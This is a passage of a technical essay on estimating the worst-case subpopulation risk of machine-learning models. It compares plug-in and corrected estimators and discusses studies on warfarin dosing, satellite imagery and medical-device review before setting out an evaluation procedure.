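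Suppose model A has the conditional loss of the normal example, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10, so its true $W_{0.1}$ is 0.476. Model B is slightly worse on average, with a mean of 0.32, but its standard deviation is only 0.07 and its true $W_{0.1}$ is 0.443. An evaluator who cares about the worst tenth should choose B. If B's errors depend mainly on age while A's depend on a complicated mix of attributes, the regression might learn B's conditional loss exactly but halve A's deviations from the mean. The plug-in estimates would then be 0.388 for A and 0.443 for B, and the evaluator would wrongly choose A.

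If the regression instead flattens both models equally, halving their deviations, the estimates are 0.388 and 0.381. The gap is then 0.007 instead of the true 0.033, and the evaluator could easily conclude that the models are equally robust.

The correction restores the right order of A and B both times, because halving the deviations does not change the ranking of cases. It does not help if the regression ranks A's cases badly. With independent noise of 0.10 in the predictions for A, A's corrected estimate averages 0.424, again below B's 0.443. The comparison therefore unfairly favors a model when it is hard for the regression to learn where that model does badly.

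Chance variation is easier to handle because each corrected estimate is an average of scores. The evaluator can take the difference between the two models' scores on each case and compute the standard error from those differences. With 10,000 cases and uncorrelated scores, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.022. If the models make many of the same mistakes and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 0.016.

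### Four models for warfarin dosing

The right dose of warfarin can vary tenfold between patients, and doctors often find it by trial and error. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium found that a linear model predicted doses at least as well on average as more complicated models. Li and colleagues asked whether this also held for the worst-served patients. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a regularised linear model), random forests and boosted trees on the warfarin data described earlier. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose.

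The four curves of estimated worst-case risk nearly coincided, even at $\alpha=5\%$, where the loss was up to six times the average. Li and colleagues conclude that the linear model is as robust as the others, and simpler. This may well be right, since all four models use the same features and probably fail on many of the same patients. But flattening would make the curves nearly coincide even if the models differed, so their closeness is weak evidence of equal robustness. Comparing the average observed losses of the patients selected for each model would be a better test.

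The sixfold increase also needs a benchmark. If every patient's prediction error followed the same normal distribution, all subpopulations would have the same expected loss and the true ratio would be 1. The largest 5% of squared errors would still average 5.6 times the overall mean. A regression that mostly reproduced individual losses could therefore give a ratio of nearly six for a model that performs equally well on every subpopulation. Boosted trees average over many patients, so they should inflate the ratio less, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much inflation remains.

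The error bars in the study show how much the results varied over 50 random seeds, with every run drawing on the same 4,788 patients. They are not enough to settle either question, because they leave out most of the uncertainty about the results in a new group of patients and all of the bias shared by the runs.

### Satellite images from later years

A second study by Li and colleagues includes a check against later data. The models assigned satellite images to 62 categories of land use. They were trained on 76,863 images taken up to 2013, and the researchers estimated their worst-case risk on another 11,483 images from the same period. The researchers then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

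Three of the four models were pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two of these were DenseNets, one trained in the ordinary way (ERM) and the other with a penalty meant to make it more robust (IRM). The third, DPN-68, had a different architecture. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, was based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and used the average of CLIP's weights before and after further training on satellite images.

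All four models were about 60% accurate on the earlier images. The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct category. This loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–18 | Loss, Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
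| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

An evaluator who chose by average loss on the earlier images would have picked DenseNet IRM, which was the least accurate model on the later ones. On the same earlier images, CLIP WiSE-FT had by far the lowest estimated worst-case risk, and its lead grew as $\alpha$ shrank. Choosing by that estimate would have picked the model that did best on the later images, both overall and in Africa, where all the models were weakest.

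Two further comparisons gave the same result. Li and colleagues matched versions of CLIP WiSE-FT to two weaker networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, so that the models in each pair had nearly equal accuracy and average loss. The estimates of $W_{0.1}$ were 3.47 against 5.05 in one pair and 3.54 against 6.07 in the other. The CLIP model was more accurate on later images in both pairs, by 5 and 3 percentage points. However, every comparison is between a CLIP model and models trained on ImageNet, so they come close to testing the same contrast several times.

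Part of the gap in worst-case loss is probably due to overconfidence. DenseNet ERM classified a third of the later African images correctly, yet its average loss on them was 5.41. A model that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a lower loss, 4.13, with an accuracy below 2%. Li and colleagues observe that DenseNet ERM is overconfident when it is wrong.

They also made the test harder by changing the temperature of CLIP WiSE-FT, a setting that makes predictions more or less confident without changing the model's answers, until its average loss matched the worst of the other models. Its average loss was originally 1.6, far better than the others, so anyone comparing average losses would have picked it as the best. The change almost certainly made the model less confident, which raises the loss on correct answers but lowers it on confident mistakes. It may therefore have removed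 the model's advantage in average loss while improving its worst-case loss relative to the others. A fairer test would set each model's temperature to minimise its own average loss.

Temperature does not affect accuracy, so the higher accuracy of CLIP WiSE-FT in 2016–2018 is good evidence that it was more robust to this shift. Its advantage in accuracy was much smaller than its advantage in loss. An evaluator who cares about wrong answers should estimate worst-case risk with 0/1 loss. Li and colleagues leave this for future work because the conditional loss is harder to estimate with 0/1 loss.

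The bias in this study probably differed between models, because the regression underestimated the extreme losses of DenseNet ERM more than those of CLIP WiSE-FT. Li and colleagues call this fortunate, since it would make the true gap between the models larger than the estimated one. They also caution that a conditional loss is an average and should vary less than individual losses, so some of the difference between predicted and individual losses is not an error. The corrected estimator would measure the error directly. The later version of the paper names this estimator as the method used, but the appendix describes an average of two plug-in estimates.

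The later images cannot show whether any of the worst-case estimates was accurate, because they come from one real shift, which need not be the worst of its size or even belong to the family. The African images, for example, included many more residential buildings than before. The estimates also depended heavily on which attributes could vary between subpopulations. They were lowest with only region and year, and much higher when land-use category was added, because a subpopulation could then consist mostly of the hardest categories.

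### The robustness certificate

An evaluator may find it easier to name an acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ than a subpopulation size. The robustness certificate is the smallest size at which worst-case risk stays within that limit:

$$\alpha^*=\inf\{\alpha:\;W_\alpha\le\bar\ell\}.$$

A small $\alpha^*$ is good. If it is 2%, every subpopulation larger than 2% has an acceptable average loss. If it is 60%, the average loss can be unacceptable on a subpopulation that includes more than half of the population. In the example of four equal groups with error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the certificate $\alpha^*$ is 50% when the acceptable loss is 0.45.

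Li and colleagues, who have also published their method in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, present it as a way to certify models. Yet they estimate $\alpha^*$ with the plug-in, even in the later version of their paper, where they use the corrected estimator for worst-case risk itself. The certificate therefore inherits the whole first-order bias. In the normal example with an acceptable loss of 0.45, the true $\alpha^*$ is about 17%. The estimates below are the sizes at which the average plug-in and corrected curves reach 0.45:

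| Learned function | α* from the plug-in | α* from the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 17% | 17% |
| With deviations halved | 0.35% | 17% |
| With independent noise | 35% | 4% |
| Best predictor from the noisy values | 4% | 4% |

The model fails on the worst sixth of the population, and its average loss on the worst hundredth is 0.567, but an evaluator using the flattened function would certify it for every subpopulation larger than about one person in 290. An evaluator using the noisy function might reject a model that is acceptable on far smaller subpopulations than the estimate suggests. Noise of the same size would also give a certificate of 17% to a model with a loss of 0.30 for everyone, although that model never exceeds the limit.

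The certificate is so sensitive because worst-case risk changes slowly with subpopulation size. For small errors,

$$\frac{\text{error in }\alpha^*}{\alpha^*}\approx\frac{\text{error in }W_{\alpha}}{W_{\alpha}-\eta},$$

with the right-hand side evaluated at $\alpha^*$. The denominator is 0.053 in the normal example, so an error of only 0.01 in worst-case risk moves the certificate from 17% to about 14% or 20%.

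Li and colleagues prove an error bound for the estimated certificate, but this bound depends on a second bound, for the error in worst-case risk, and has a denominator that comes from the learned function. Flattening makes that denominator very small. For the flattened function in the table, the theorem allows the true $\alpha^*$ to be more than 300 times the estimate. It is actually 47 times the estimate, so the theorem holds but would not have helped the evaluator detect the error.

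The plug-in curve has the practical advantage that it never rises as $\alpha$ grows, so a simple search finds where it crosses the acceptable loss. The corrected curve can rise in places, as Jeong and Namkoong point out, so it may cross that loss more than once unless the evaluator sorts the estimates as Kallus does.

It is safer to use the corrected estimates to show where a model fails. If the lower confidence limit for $W_\alpha$ is above the acceptable loss, then $\alpha^*$ is larger than $\alpha$. The evaluator can start at a size chosen in advance, say 5%, and move to larger sizes until the lower limit no longer exceeds the acceptable loss. Because the order is fixed and the search stops the first time this happens, testing several sizes does not increase the risk of a false alarm. With 10,000 cases and accurate ranking in the normal example, the search would typically stop near 10%.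 The evaluator could then say with 95% confidence that the model fails on some subpopulation of about a tenth of the population. The search gives no upper limit on $\alpha^*$, which a certificate of safety would need.

Jeong and Namkoong use corrected estimates in a similar way to study Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2009 survey data with 82,993 observations, enrolment significantly increased visits to the doctor on average, but not in the worst-case subpopulation of 80%. Over the following decade the population changed and the average effect also stopped being significant, so the worst-case result was a useful warning. But an effect can lose significance at a smaller $\alpha$ just because the estimate becomes noisier, so a crossing point based on significance depends on the size of the survey as well as on the treatment.

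### How many cases the evaluation needs

Suppose an evaluator will approve a model only if its estimated worst-case risk is clearly below the acceptable loss. A model exactly at the limit should pass at most 5% of the time, and a model that is better than the limit by $\epsilon$ should pass at least 80% of the time. Jeong and Namkoong give the required number of cases as

$$n\ge\frac{6.2\,\sigma_\alpha^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

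where $\sigma_\alpha^2$ is the variance of a single corrected score. The factor 6.2 is $(1.645+0.842)^2$, from the normal quantiles for 5% and 80%.

With 0/1 loss in the normal example and $\epsilon=0.05$, the requirements are:

| Subpopulation size α | Variance of a score | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.21 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6,200 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 12,500 |
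| 0.01 | 25 | 61,000 |

Evaluating the worst tenth thus takes about twelve times as many cases as evaluating the average. Halving $\alpha$ roughly doubles the number of cases needed, and halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it. An evaluator who has no data yet can approximate the variance as $W_\alpha(1-W_\alpha)/\alpha$. Setting $W_\alpha$ to 0.5 maximizes this approximation and gives about $1.55/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ cases.

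The formula accounts only for chance variation. If the regression in the normal example has noise of 0.10, the corrected estimate of $W_{0.1}$ is 0.051 too low on average, which is as large as the difference the evaluator hoped to detect. A model exactly at the limit would then pass about 83% of the time instead of 5%. If the bias stayed the same, collecting more cases would make this mistake more likely, because the estimate would vary less around the wrong value. A larger dataset reduces the bias only if it improves the regression's ranking.

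### Use in medical-device review

Medical regulators already ask how a model performs on different groups of patients. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes analyses by age, sex and race, by scanner and imaging protocol, and by the type or size of disease. Some studies recruit enough patients to measure performance in each subgroup with a set precision, while others just report each result with a confidence interval. Reviewers mostly use the results for the device's label, but give them more weight when a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup. These analyses generally require someone to know in advance which groups matter.

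Worst-case methods could help find groups that nobody has named. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) funded the 2021 work by Subbaswamy and colleagues. They wrote their sepsis study from the viewpoint of an FDA reviewer and suggested using the results for warning labels. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the method, but the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools in it.

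Members of the same group later worked with researchers at the FDA's device centre on a method called AFISP. It first finds the subpopulation of each size on which a model performs worst, then learns rules, with at most three attributes each, that describe who is in it. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) tests AFISP on a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. The test used 60,998 patient encounters from five hospitals and 91 attributes, including more than 80 medical conditions.

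The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a patient who deteriorated a higher score than one who did not. AUROC was 0.986 for the whole population and 0.919 for the worst 5%. They set the minimum at 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model, and performance fell below it when the worst-case subpopulation was about 10% of the whole. This is the robustness certificate with a different measure of performance. However, AFISP selects patients by their conditional loss, while AUROC depends on comparisons between patients, so another subpopulation of the same size could have an even lower AUROC.

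The rules identified 13 subgroups. The worst, with an AUROC of 0.81, was 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Adding training data from this subgroup improved the model's performance both there and overall. The researchers found and tested the subgroups in the same data, so the reported AUROCs may be slightly too low, although selection is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.81 and 0.986. They also had no patients from outside the hospital network.

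Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues also tested whether AFISP could find a weakness they had planted in artificial data. It found the affected subgroup in 83% of trials. SliceFinder, which searches every combination of up to two attributes, found it in 95%, but becomes far slower as the number of attributes grows. On the hospital data, SliceFinder returned 748 overlapping groups, too many for a reviewer to examine easily. The artificial test used only ten binary attributes and 10,000 cases, so AFISP could miss more in a harder problem. The study shows how a reviewer might use such a method, but does not report a regulatory decision that relied on one.

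### An evaluation procedure

An evaluator can guard against most of these errors with ordinary tools:

1. Choose the attributes, subpopulation size, loss and acceptable level before looking at the model's losses. Otherwise it is easy to settle on the combination that gives the preferred answer. The sample-size formula shows whether the chosen $\alpha$ is realistic for the data.

2. Keep the evaluation data separate from the model's training data, and use cross-fitting within it. All records from one patient, or all images of one place, should go into the same fold, because near-copies in different folds would let the regression memorise losses. The threshold should come from cases that did not train the regression.

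3. Test how well the regression ranks held-out cases. Sort them into tenths by predicted loss and compute the average observed loss in each. In the normal example these averages would rise from 0.124 to 0.476 with an exact regression, but only from 0.176 to 0.424 with noise of 0.10. If they barely rise, either the model is equally good everywhere or the regression has failed. To tell which, plant a weakness by changing the recorded losses of a known group so that its error rate is 0.60, then repeat the analysis. A regression that cannot find this group could also miss a real one of similar size.

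4. Report both the plug-in and the corrected estimate for several learners, such as a linear model, a random forest and boosted trees. A corrected estimate well above the plug-in suggests that the regression flattened the highest losses, while one well below it suggests noise. Because ranking errors only lower the corrected estimate on average, the learner with the highest one may have found a weakness that the others missed. To allow for picking the highest of three, the evaluator can use a 98.3% lower limit for each instead of a 95% one.

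5. Compute confidence intervals from the corrected scores. Variation between random seeds is worth reporting as a sign of unstable regressions, but it does not replace the interval. When comparing models, use the differences between their scores on the same cases.

6. Examine the people or cases in the selected subpopulation. Simple rules like those from AFISP can show what they have in common, and running a second model on them can show whether they are hard for every model. The recorded outcomes also need checking, including those of groups that appear to do well. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of long-term opioid use after surgery that seemed to work much better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for white patients. The gap shrank after the researchers matched patients with similar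 characteristics. They suspect that problems such as unequal access to care had inflated the measured performance. Where possible, the evaluator should collect new cases from the selected subpopulation and measure the loss on them directly.

7. Give a low estimate less weight than a high one, because ranking errors can hide a weakness. A lower limit above the acceptable loss is reason enough to hold a model back. A low estimate should count in the model's favour only if the regression found the planted weakness, and even then the evaluator should check separately any named group that is too small to dominate a subpopulation of size $\alpha$.
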